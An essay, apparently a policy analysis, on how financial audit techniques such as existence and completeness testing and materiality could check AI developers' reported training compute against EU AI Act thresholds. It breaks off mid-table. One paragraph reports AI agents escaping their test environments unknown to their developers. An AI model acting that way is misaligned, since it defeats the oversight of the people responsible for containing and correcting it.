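# Financial audit methods for checking reported AI training compute

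## What a financial audit does and what a compute report claims

A financial audit is an independent examination of a company's accounts. Management prepares the accounts, and an outside auditor tests them against fixed accounting rules and gives a written opinion on whether they follow those rules. Shareholders and lenders rely on this opinion because they cannot inspect the company's books themselves. An audit required by law is called a statutory audit.

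AI developers now make a comparable statement about the computation used to train their models. Training a large model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and some legal duties depend on how much computation the training took. The developer counts the computation and reports the total, which outsiders have little means of checking. Auditors have long experience in testing figures prepared by an interested party, so some of their methods might work on this one.

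### How an audit runs

An audit needs one set of rules for how a company draws up its accounts and another for how the auditor tests them. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a US government study of accountability for AI, describes who writes both sets for American public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, recognises accounting rules written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit. Another non-profit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, sets auditing standards, registers audit firms and inspects their work, under SEC oversight. Auditors call the accounting rules "criteria", meaning the rules against which they test a statement.

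An audit starts from management's claims. A line in the accounts such as "owed by customers: €40 million" contains several assertions, which are specific claims that can be true or false independently of each other. One is existence, meaning that the customers are real and owe the money. Another is completeness. Auditors worry about it more when they check a company's debts, where it means that the accounts include everything the company owes. A misstatement is any difference between what the accounts report and what the criteria require, whether it comes from a mistake or fraud.

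An audit begins with risk assessment. The auditor learns how the business makes money, how its records are created, who can change them, and who would gain from a wrong figure. If managers earn a bonus on December sales, they have a reason to book January's sales early, so the auditor plans more work around the turn of the year. At this stage the auditor also decides how large an error must be before it could change a reader's decision, a judgment auditors call materiality.

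The auditor then gathers evidence. Some of it concerns the company's controls, such as whether anyone other than the salesperson has to approve an invoice. The rest concerns the figures themselves. The auditor inspects contracts and delivery notes, recalculates totals, compares this year's margin with last year's, and writes to banks and customers to ask what balance their own records show. A large company has too many transactions to check them all, so much of this work uses samples. A delivery note that doesn't match its invoice may be a typing error, or it may show that the auditor originally underestimated the risk and needs to widen the tests.

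After testing, the auditor adds up the misstatements, asks management to correct them, and considers what misstatements might remain in the untested records. In a clean opinion, the auditor states that the accounts follow the criteria in all material respects. If they do not, the auditor can qualify the opinion on a particular point, or issue an adverse opinion if the problem affects the accounts as a whole. An auditor who could not get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion. This last option matters for AI because a developer might have good reasons to keep secret the very records that a test would need.

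### Training compute and how developers estimate it

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. In a compute report, a developer tells a regulator or the public how much training compute a model used.

Regulators use training compute as a stand-in for a model's capability, and so for its potential danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives four reasons. Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, long before anyone can test the finished model. It tracks cost, so a rule based on it falls on the developers with the most money. Third parties such as cloud companies may be able to check it without seeing how the model works. It is also linked to performance, since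 across 231 language models, those trained with more compute tended to predict text better.

Training compute has become a less reliable guide to a model's capability. Better algorithms extract more capability from the same computation every year, and techniques applied after the main training phase can sharpen particular skills with little extra compute. Erben and colleagues concede both points but still regard training compute as the best measure available before release. This dispute matters little to an auditor, who would certify only that the reported number follows the counting rules, just as an auditor of a company's profit does not certify that profit is a good guide to the company's worth.

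There are two usual ways to arrive at the number. The hardware-based estimate multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of accelerators × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Accelerators are the chips that do the computation, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). Their peak speed is listed in the manufacturer's datasheet and depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. An Nvidia H100 reaches close to 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit ones. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. Chips fall short of peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for other chips. The method captures whatever ran on the machines, however unusual the training technique, but it cannot separate one kind of work from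 another when both share the same chip.

The architecture-based estimate ignores the machines and counts the arithmetic that the model's design requires. A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter. Working backwards to adjust the parameters costs about four more. The total is therefore:

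training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

By the simple formula, training a model with 100 billion parameters on about 13.3 trillion tokens takes 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count. The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the training texts, but the amount is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%.

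The same study recommends that regulators ask for both estimates and compare them. The two methods have differed by up to a factor of two when outsiders had to guess some of the inputs, and the results are closer with full information. Under the study's proposal, a gap of more than a factor of ten would be evidence of non-compliance. By the study's own account, the comparison cannot expose a determined fraud, because the developer supplies the inputs to both estimates.

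Developers commonly calculate utilisation from tokens processed per second, model size and the hardware's peak speed. If they do, the hardware-based estimate already depends on the token and parameter counts, so it will agree almost by construction with the estimate made directly from those counts. An auditor would want to know where the 40% or 50% utilisation figure came from before relying on the match. Readings from the chips themselves, or from electricity meters, would be stronger evidence.

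### Who has to report

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit duties. It regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have extra obligations. Under *Article 51* of the amended Act, as published by the European Commission, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so belongs in the systemic-risk class, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

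Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of when its model meets the condition, or of when it becomes known that it will. The notification must include the information needed to show this, but the article does not require an auditor's opinion. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. If the Commission learns of a model it was not notified about, it can designate that model as posing systemic risk.

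The words "becomes known that it will" mean that a developer may have to report compute it has not yet used. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the main training run starts, when it has fixed the design and committed the machines. A notification filed then describes a plan. An auditor can test whether the plan's assumptions are reasonable, but must wait for a later report to check the reported compute against what the machines did.

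The European Commission's *Article 53* imposes a broader duty, requiring providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises them. As Erben and colleagues note, this documentation must include the computational resources used in training (for example, the number of floating-point operations), training time, and known or estimated energy use. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model is in the systemic-risk class. The duty applies well below 10^25 FLOP, since a European Commission summary page gives 10^23 FLOP as the threshold for general-purpose models that can generate language.

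These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission has also consulted on detailed draft rules for its evaluations, which cover access to source code, model weights and infrastructure, and set criteria for the independence of outside experts (LexisNexis, *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*).

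The early requests show how supervision by self-report works in practice, although they did not centre on compute. In November 2026 the Commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists that her staff had put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies do report incidents, but that the Commission lacks an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A company could similarly misreport its compute without meaning to, because it does not know the correct figure.

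The threshold may change, although the law as amended to 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25 FLOP. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would soon pass it and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. Erben and colleagues had already proposed 10^26 FLOP.

American rules have also used compute thresholds. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 FLOP per second, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. As signed, the Act requires developers to publish safety documents and report incidents, but not to state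 the FLOP figure. They still have to know the figure to determine whether the Act applies to them.

### The missing standard

The EU does not yet have an equivalent of an auditing standard for compute. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. The Commission instead refers providers to a code of practice.

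Erben and colleagues found no standardised method for measuring training compute across different designs and training techniques, though they drafted their own guidance, drawing on earlier guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The AI Act allows the European Commission to set calculation methods so that documentation becomes "comparable and verifiable". Until it does, the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply some counting rules. An auditor checking a compute report under the Act would therefore have some criteria, but would have to borrow testing methods from elsewhere.

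### A worked example

Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model with 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 20% below the EU threshold. The case is invented, but the quantities are realistic. We can measure machine time in node-days, each of which is one server of eight accelerators running for one day.

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Reported training compute | 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Accelerators | 4,096 (512 servers of eight) |
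| Peak speed of each accelerator | 10^15 FLOP per second |
| Utilisation | 40% |
| Training time | about 56.5 days |
| Machine time of the reported run | about 28,935 node-days |
| Machine time of the whole fleet in the period | 100,000 node-days |
| Machine time labelled inference or research | 71,065 node-days |

The arithmetic is consistent, since 4,096 accelerators each running at 40% of 10^15 FLOP per second for 56.5 days produce 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, one node-day yields about 2.76 × 10^20 FLOP, and the developer would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 36,169 node-days. According to the developer's own labels, the rest of the fleet was used for research or for inference, which means running finished models for users.

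According to Erben and colleagues, such reporting can fail when the developer understates the compute used in a declared run or leaves a run undeclared.

A small misstatement could keep the reported total below the threshold. If true utilisation was 50% rather than 40%, the same machines in the same weeks produced 10^25 FLOP, and anything above 50% puts the model over the threshold. Alternatively, every figure for the reported run may be right, but a later phase of training on the same model is among the 71,065 node-days labelled "research". About 7,234 node-days, roughly a tenth of the machine time outside the reported run, would close the gap to the threshold. Comparing the two formulas might not show whether the model crossed it, because an architecture-based estimate within a factor of two of the reported figure could be as high as 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

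An undeclared run trains a separate model, for which the regulator has received no report. At 40% utilisation, a second model above the threshold would need just over 36,169 node-days, which the unreported part of the fleet could supply in just over half its available time. The declared run's logs would not record this second run, so an auditor could verify every line of them and give a clean opinion on the report without detecting it.

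Both are failures of completeness, but they require different evidence. An auditor can recalculate the records of a declared run and trace them back to the machines. To find an undeclared run, the auditor has to start from the 100,000 node-days and check what each one was used for.

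## Counting rules and the direction of error

An auditor needs criteria for judging whether a figure is right or wrong. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work on information other than historical accounts, requires the auditor to decide whether those criteria are suitable before taking the job. Suitable criteria have five characteristics. They are relevant if they produce information that helps readers make decisions, and complete if they leave out nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions. They are reliable if different people measuring the same thing would get reasonably consistent results. They must also be neutral, or free from bias, and understandable to the people who will read the report.

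Without such criteria, two auditors could give different opinions on the same compute report and neither would be wrong.

### What the existing rules count

The counting rules closest to law are in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. An auditor could therefore confirm that a compute report follows the guidelines, which is a narrower claim than saying it follows the Act.

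When a provider works out whether its model belongs in the systemic-risk class, the Commission generally wants it to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For a model outside that class, "training compute" means only the compute that directly contributed to updating the parameters. One model can therefore have two correct figures under the same document, so a compute report needs to state which one it gives.

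The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute contains developers' own counting rules, and Erben and colleagues drafted another set. The three sets differ in how they treat several activities that surround a training run.

| Activity | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Count, unless the data is publicly accessible | No rule | Leave out if other models could reuse the data |
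| Synthetic samples generated but discarded | Count, on the same condition | No rule | Leave out, on the same condition |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | Leave out | No rule | Leave out, but count running it |
| Failed experiments and discarded branches | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out |
| Recomputation to save memory | Leave out | Leave out | No rule |

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has produced. Developers often generate more than they need and keep the best. Under the Commission's rule, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. Erben and colleagues would rather treat reusable synthetic data like text written by people, for which no compute is counted. They also doubt that anyone could establish a consistent compute figure per sample, since one developer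 may keep one answer in ten and another one in a hundred. They acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals name synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a "parent" model, which is usually larger. Chips normally store the intermediate results of the forward pass, which are used to adjust the parameters. Recomputation saves memory by deleting these results and calculating them again later. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't count the extra arithmetic because it doesn't make the model more capable.

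The counting rules' shared exclusion of failed experiments leaves out a lot of computation. Denain and Wu, in Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe the final run as the last step in a long process in which companies run experiments at various scales, test ideas and train models that they never release.

Counting all of this would leave developers no excluded category in which to put computation they would rather not report, and it would give auditors a total that is easier to test. But a single experiment may inform several later models, so someone would have to divide its compute among them. The total would also be less informative about any one model. Similarly, Erben and colleagues leave experiments out because they see them as contributing to general progress in the field.

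### One model, two totals

The developer in the worked example reported 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose that it also used another model, with 400 billion parameters, to write synthetic training text. This second model wrote 3 trillion tokens, of which the developer kept the best 300 billion, and it published none of the text. Writing a token takes only a forward pass, at about two operations per parameter:

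2 × (4 × 10^11 parameters) × (3 × 10^12 tokens) = 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

Under Erben and colleagues' rules, the total remains 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, because the text could also train other models. The European Commission's rules bring it to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the model over the threshold. Most of the difference comes from text the developer discarded. Counting only the 300 billion tokens it kept would give a total of 8.24 × 10^24 FLOP.

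The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. As worded, the exemption might let the developer bring its total back down to 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP by publishing the text, without changing the model. The annex does not set a date by which the data must be public.

The rules differ even more on models built from other models. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one. They would count only the largest component, for a total of 10^25 FLOP, while the Commission's rule would add all ten, for a total of 10^26. They concede that a developer could use their rule to hide compute, but they see no evidence yet that this would become common.

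Recomputation affects the auditor's evidence. Repeating every forward pass adds two operations per parameter and token to the usual six, so chips that recomputed everything would perform about 1.07 × 10^25 operations in a run whose correct total is 8.0 × 10^24. An auditor reading utilisation from the chips would see about 53% instead of 40%. This would look like the understated utilisation described in the worked example, but the report would be correct. Chip readings are good evidence only after the auditor subtracts the operations that the criteria exclude.

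### Are the rules suitable for an audit?

All three sets are weak on relevance. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the main phase of training accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data, further training in reasoning, and reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Regulatory frameworks often do not count the compute these use. The Commission's annex covers synthetic data but leaves out the training of parent models and reward models. A small model distilled from a very large one can therefore be highly capable and still have a low reported compute figure.

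The Forum's brief is also incomplete for EU purposes because it has no rule on synthetic data. The Commission considers an exhaustive list impossible because training methods change too quickly, so it relies on its general rule to cover new ones. This rule makes its criteria more complete but less reliable, since two competent people can disagree about whether an activity contributed to a model's capabilities. For example, the Commission excludes experiments that improve a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". It is unclear whether this exclusion applies when an AI system runs the experiments and adjusts the training recipe itself.

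The Commission's precision rule creates another reliability problem because it lets providers use any estimation method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure.

Erben and colleagues want to reduce differences between methods by averaging the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates, which differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 comparisons. But their study uses the geometric mean in the main text and the harmonic mean in the annex. Suppose the two estimates are 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP. The geometric mean is just over 10^25 and the harmonic mean is about 9.9 × 10^24, so the choice of mean determines whether the model crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

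The Forum's rules deserve the closest scrutiny for neutrality because its members are the companies that would have to report. Its exclusions have technical reasons, but all of them lower the reported figure. If several variants of one model exceed a threshold, the Forum would also have developers report only the best variant in a fixed period, such as six months. Each developer could choose the best variant using its own overall evaluation.

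The Commission's annex is the easiest to defend as a basis for an audit. It explains both formulas and includes worked calculations for eight models, which make the rules easier to understand. It also tells providers to document their assumptions, method and uncertainties. An auditor could go further and require the compute report itself to list the main judgments, such as which experiments the developer left out, much as companies describe their accounting policies in the notes to their accounts.

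The auditor must also use the version of the guidelines in force. The European Commission first published its guidelines on general-purpose AI on 18 July 2025. A legal update on changes to the AI Act (Mondaq, 2026) dates them to 18 July 2026, but the year is probably an error rather than evidence of a new edition. Because the Commission can revise or withdraw the guidelines whenever experience makes it necessary, a report should name the edition it follows.

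### Existence, completeness and where to start

Once the criteria are settled, the auditor can test the claims inside the report. In the worked example, existence means that the declared run happened and used the 28,935 node-days attributed to it. Completeness means that the total also includes any later training phase and any synthetic data that the criteria count. (ISAE 3000 also uses "complete" for criteria, but that describes the rules and not the report.)

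These two assertions require tests that run in opposite directions. To test existence, an auditor picks an entry in the books and looks for evidence that supports it. If the books show that a customer owes €1 million, the auditor asks for the contract, the delivery note and the eventual payment. A made-up customer would appear in the books, so this test could find it.

A test that starts from the company's books cannot find a supplier's bill that the company never recorded. To find unrecorded bills, the auditor starts with delivery records, suppliers' own statements and payments made after the end of the year, and checks whether each one matches an entry in the books.

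In directional testing, auditors check assets mainly for overstatement and liabilities mainly for understatement, because managers usually want the company to look richer than it is.

### Is a compute report like a liability?

Auditors should test a reported compute figure just below a legal threshold for understatement, as they would a debt, if four conditions hold: the developer benefits from a low figure, understatement would harm readers more than overstatement, the omitted computation leaves no trace in the records used to prepare the report, and evidence of it exists elsewhere.

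A developer near the threshold gains from underreporting, because a total below 10^25 FLOP avoids the presumption of systemic risk and the duties that follow. The incentive is weaker for a developer well above the threshold, since one that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have to hide four-fifths of its compute to get below it. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when its compute is below the threshold, which further weakens the incentive.

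A reported compute figure that is too low does more harm to a regulator than one that is too high, because the regulator may leave a dangerous model unsupervised. If the figure is too high, the developer takes on duties it did not owe, so it has a strong reason to find the mistake itself. Like the regulator, a bank is at risk from figures that are too low when it lends to a company with hidden debts.

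Only some errors leave no trace in the declared run's logs. A later training phase labelled "research" would not appear there, nor would the generation of synthetic data. Understated utilisation, however, affects a reported number that the auditor can recalculate.

The last premise, that evidence exists elsewhere, is the weakest. A supplier will eventually ask for money it is owed, even if the debt is missing from the company's accounts. A cloud company will also bill for its machines, but the bill doesn't depend on whether the developer used them to train a model or serve users. Erben and colleagues note that estimates from a cloud company's records give only an upper limit on the size of a training run. A developer could also split its work among several cloud companies, or belong to the same corporate group as its supplier.

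The comparison therefore gives the auditor the right starting point, the machine time of the whole fleet, but not the independent witnesses who help an auditor find a company's debts.

Some developers have the opposite motive, to overstate their compute. Suppose the same developer tells investors it trained its model with 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation this would take about 72,338 node-days, but the developer ran only 28,935. An auditor who starts from the fleet and checks that all real training appears in the report will find nothing missing. To find the invented node-days, the auditor has to start from the report and ask for the job records behind each part of the total, as auditors do when they check that a reported asset exists.

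Regulation could give developers a reason to exaggerate their compute. Erben and colleagues discuss the option of setting a threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, so that it moves with the market. They warn that leading developers might then disclose information strategically to influence the threshold. A developer that claimed 10^27 FLOP for a run that used 5 × 10^26 would double the threshold from 5 × 10^25 to 10^26, and some of its smaller models might escape regulation.

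Whether the auditor should test for overstatement or understatement depends on who will read the report and what the developer wants from them. If a developer gives different figures to regulators and investors, the auditor can compare them with very little effort. The figures may differ for an honest reason, such as the treatment of synthetic data, but the developer should be able to explain the gap using stated criteria.

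### Records without a second entry

Companies keep their accounts by double entry, recording every transaction in at least two accounts. A sale on credit, for example, increases both the company's income and the amount that customers owe it. A manager who invents a sale must therefore invent a customer's debt as well. No cash will arrive to settle that debt, so the manager has to invent a payment or write the debt off, and each step leaves more for an auditor to find.

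Double entry also makes directional testing more efficient. An invented sale overstates both income and what customers owe, so an auditor testing customers' debts for overstatement also learns something about income. An unrecorded bill understates both costs and liabilities, so testing liabilities for understatement can reveal the missing cost.

Compute logs don't use double-entry bookkeeping, so if an engineer changes a job's label from "training" to "research", no other account goes out of balance. A test for overstatement therefore provides little evidence about understatement, and an auditor concerned about both has to test for each separately.

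The objection is sound, but it overstates how well double entry catches omissions. A company that leaves out a bill leaves out both entries, so its books still balance. The omission usually surfaces later, when the company pays the supplier and has no recorded debt to match the payment. Compute reporting mainly lacks this later event, because nothing has to be settled after the training run ends.

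One reply is that every server is either in use or idle on any given day, so the node-days recorded for each use, including idle time, must add up to the fleet's capacity. In the worked example, 28,935 node-days of declared training and 71,065 of other work make 100,000. If a developer deleted 7,234 node-days of later training, the total would fall short, so it has to put them under another heading.

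This may be enough for a small developer. Even at 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range, the accelerators in the example would need about 24,100 node-days to reach 10^25 FLOP. If the auditor can show that the developer had fewer node-days than that over the model's whole development, the developer could not have hidden a run above the threshold by relabelling, as long as the peak speed is right and it used no other machines.

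The sum is much less conclusive for the developer in the example. At 40% utilisation, the whole fleet could have produced about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is far above the threshold. Moving 7,234 node-days from "training" to "research" leaves the total at 100,000. The developer could also record training as idle time. If it lists a tenth of the fleet as idle or under repair, that is 10,000 node-days, more than enough to hide 7,234 node-days of training. The sum also covers only time, so it cannot show whether the chips ran at 40% or 50% of their peak speed, and it omits machines that the auditor doesn't know about.

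The auditor can therefore use fleet capacity to check how much machine time the developer accounts for, but still needs separate evidence of what the machines did. Some of that evidence may be in the company's financial records. For instance, time labelled "inference" should bear some relation to the number of tokens that customers paid for. No customer pays for time labelled "research", so that label most needs checking.

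CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues for a general standard of compute accounting. Many large companies already log their compute use by project, and cloud companies give customers tools for tracking it. But the records follow no common standard, and sometimes differ even between divisions of the same company. CSET contrasts this with financial accounting, where a company can use several banks and still combine everything in one set of books under Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, the American accounting rules. It wants standards bodies such as NIST, ISO and IEEE to develop an equivalent with the companies that already track their compute.

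Such a standard would help with reliability because, if every cloud company reported usage in the same format, an auditor could add up a developer's machine time across suppliers. That would make it harder to hide a run by splitting it. The standard would also fill a gap in the present rules from the Commission and the Forum, which cover what counts towards one model. An auditor looking for omissions needs records of the whole fleet.

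Financial accounting rules build on double entry and on bank records that the company does not control. A common format for reporting compute would not create a second entry, but a compute standard could come closer by requiring two records for every block of machine time. Whoever supplied the machines would record the amount, and the developer would record the purpose and the model that benefited. The developer would still decide which purpose to record, but it would have to do so for every node-day, and an auditor could ask for evidence for any of them.

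## Materiality, or how large an error matters

An auditor who knows which way a compute report is likely to be wrong must still decide how large an error has to be to count as material. A smaller error can also matter to a reader because of the kind of error it is.

The international definition of materiality is in the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Auditing 320* (2010). Under this definition, misstatements are material if one could reasonably expect them, individually or together, to influence the economic decisions users make based on the accounts. The auditor considers the needs of users as a group, and may assume that they know something about business, read the accounts with care and accept that some figures are estimates.

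American courts use a similar test. The Supreme Court treats a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available". The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) quotes this test and treats it as the same in substance as the definition in American accounting guidance.

The main reader of a compute report is a regulator, who mostly wants to know whether the model belongs in the systemic-risk class. The IAASB describes a similar case in its notes on public bodies. Legislators and regulators are often the main readers of a public body's accounts, and they may use them to make decisions that are not economic. The law also influences what counts as material to these readers.

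The "total mix" also matters because the European Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. An error in the compute figure may matter less if the Commission already knows that the model is highly capable. But an error that moves the model across the threshold still changes who has to make the argument, because below it the Commission must justify designation.

### Setting the amounts

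Overall materiality is the amount above which an auditor expects an error to matter to readers of the accounts as a whole. To set it, auditors usually start with a percentage of some figure in the accounts. The IAASB gives the examples of 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of total revenue or expenses for a non-profit organisation.

These percentages are conventions. The IAASB accepts that higher or lower ones may suit a particular company, and SEC staff wrote that exclusive reliance on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". The Financial Accounting Standards Board had earlier declined to set a general formula. It noted that official guidance for particular disclosures ranged from 1% to 10%, and that studies gave conflicting results on whether auditors followed a common rule.

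Suppose a company has a pre-tax profit of €20 million, and its auditor sets overall materiality at 5%, or €1 million. An auditor who looked only for single errors above €1 million could miss three errors of €400,000, totaling €1.2 million. Auditors therefore plan their tests around a lower amount, called performance materiality, which might be €700,000 in this case. The lower amount allows for small errors that add up and for errors that nobody finds. The IAASB leaves the amount to the auditor's judgment, which depends partly on what earlier audits found.

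The auditor also sets an amount, perhaps €50,000 here, below which errors are "clearly trivial" and need not be recorded. *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025), issued by the FRC, the British audit regulator, states that "clearly trivial" does not mean "not material". A clearly trivial error must be of a wholly smaller order of magnitude. The auditor would record an error of €60,000 even though it is far below €1 million.

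The FRC suggests sorting the errors on this list into three kinds. Factual misstatements, such as an invoice entered twice, are beyond doubt. Judgmental misstatements arise from management judgments that the auditor considers unreasonable. Projected misstatements are the auditor's estimate of the error in a whole set of records, based on the errors in a sample.

If management refuses to correct an error on the list, the auditor has to find out why and then decide whether the uncorrected errors are material, individually or together. If the running total comes close to materiality, the auditor has to reconsider the audit plan, because undetected errors could push the total over that threshold.

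### When a small error is material

In the late 1990s Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, complained that some companies deliberately recorded errors within a percentage ceiling and dismissed them as immaterial. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* links this complaint to the bulletin that SEC staff issued in 1999. In one of the bulletin's examples, a company has overstated its net income by 4%, and management and the auditor conclude that this is acceptable because it is below 5%. The SEC staff disagreed. They accepted a 5% rule as a first step, but said the auditor must then consider the circumstances.

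One such circumstance is an error that turns a loss into a profit. A company with revenue of €500 million and a loss of €0.5 million would report a profit of €0.5 million if it booked €1 million of next year's sales early, at no extra cost. The error is only 0.2% of revenue, but it could easily change an investor's view of the company. The staff also list errors that hide a missed profit forecast, trigger a manager's bonus, or affect whether the company complies with a loan agreement or a regulation.

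The last item on that list applies to compute. An understatement that moves a model's reported compute from above 10^25 FLOP to below it changes the developer's legal duties, however small a percentage of the total it is.

In the staff's view, a manager's intent can also be strong evidence that an error is material, although it does not make the error material. Managers who adjust a figure presumably believe that readers will care about the difference. Suppose that the developer in the worked example had labelled as "research" 300 node-days of training, or about 8.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 1% of the reported total. The auditor might need only a correction if an engineer did it by accident, but would have reason to doubt every other label if a manager ordered it. The FRC likewise lets the auditor leave an error off the list only if it is trivial in its nature and circumstances as well as its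 size.

A developer may also plan a training run to finish at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to stay below the threshold. If the reported figure is correct, the developer has misstated nothing. The auditor should test such a report more closely, but a figure just below the threshold is not by itself evidence of an error.

American law requires listed companies to keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail", and a deliberate misstatement can break this rule even if it is immaterial. An auditor who finds an illegal act must make sure that the company's audit committee knows about it, unless the act is clearly inconsequential. Regulators could adopt a similar rule for compute records, so that deliberate mislabelling would be a breach even if the error were far below the materiality threshold.

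### A percentage or the distance to the threshold?

An auditor could set materiality for a compute report at a fixed percentage, as auditors do with profit, or at the gap between the reported figure and the threshold. The two approaches give very different amounts. The table uses 5% for the fixed percentage and converts the gap into node-days at the worked example's rate.

| Reported training compute (FLOP) | Distance to 10^25 FLOP | Distance as a share of the report | Distance in node-days | 5% of the report |
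|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 100% | 18,084 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 8.0 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 25% | 7,234 | 4.0 × 10^23 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 | about 1% | 362 | 4.95 × 10^23 |

If materiality were fixed at 5% of the reported total, the auditor of the smallest report would be looking for errors a twentieth of the size needed to change the legal result. The auditor of the largest report could accept an understatement of 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP as immaterial, even though the correct total would be 1.035 × 10^25, above the threshold. For a report of about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 5% equals the gap between the reported total and the threshold. A fixed 5% is stricter than the threshold requires for smaller reports and too lenient for larger ones.

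Any report that falsely puts a model below the threshold must contain an error larger than the distance between the reported compute and the threshold. Setting materiality at that distance therefore designs the audit to look for errors large enough to hide a crossing. A developer can raise materiality by reporting less compute, but it then has to hide more. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and a developer really used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Reporting 5.0 × 10^24 instead of 9.9 × 10^24 would make materiality fifty times higher, at 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but the developer would have to hide 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still more than materiality.

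The method is less useful very close to the threshold. If a developer reports 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP, the gap to the threshold is equivalent to only 36 of the 100,000 node-days the example fleet ran. Few records are likely to be that accurate.

It is also useful only to readers who care about that one threshold. Investors may want to compare developers, and the European Commission's guidelines set other compute thresholds, including some for companies that modify existing models. If the threshold moved to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, an audit of the 5.0 × 10^24 report that allowed for an error of 5.0 × 10^24 would be nearly useless. An auditor could therefore use the distance alone when the opinion covers only whether a model is below the threshold, and the smaller of the two amounts when the report has several kinds of reader.

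The distance also changes how errors add up. For the report of 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the auditor might set overall materiality at 2.0 × 10^24, performance materiality at 1.5 × 10^24, and the clearly trivial level at 1.0 × 10^23. Suppose the auditor then finds three understatements:

| Finding | Kind of misstatement | Amount (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 node-days of fine-tuning missing from the report | Factual | 4.1 × 10^23 |
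| Experiments left out as failed, although software fed their results into the final run | Judgmental | 6.0 × 10^23 |
| Training found in a sample of "research" time, projected to all such time | Projected | 8.3 × 10^23 |
| Total | | 1.84 × 10^24 |

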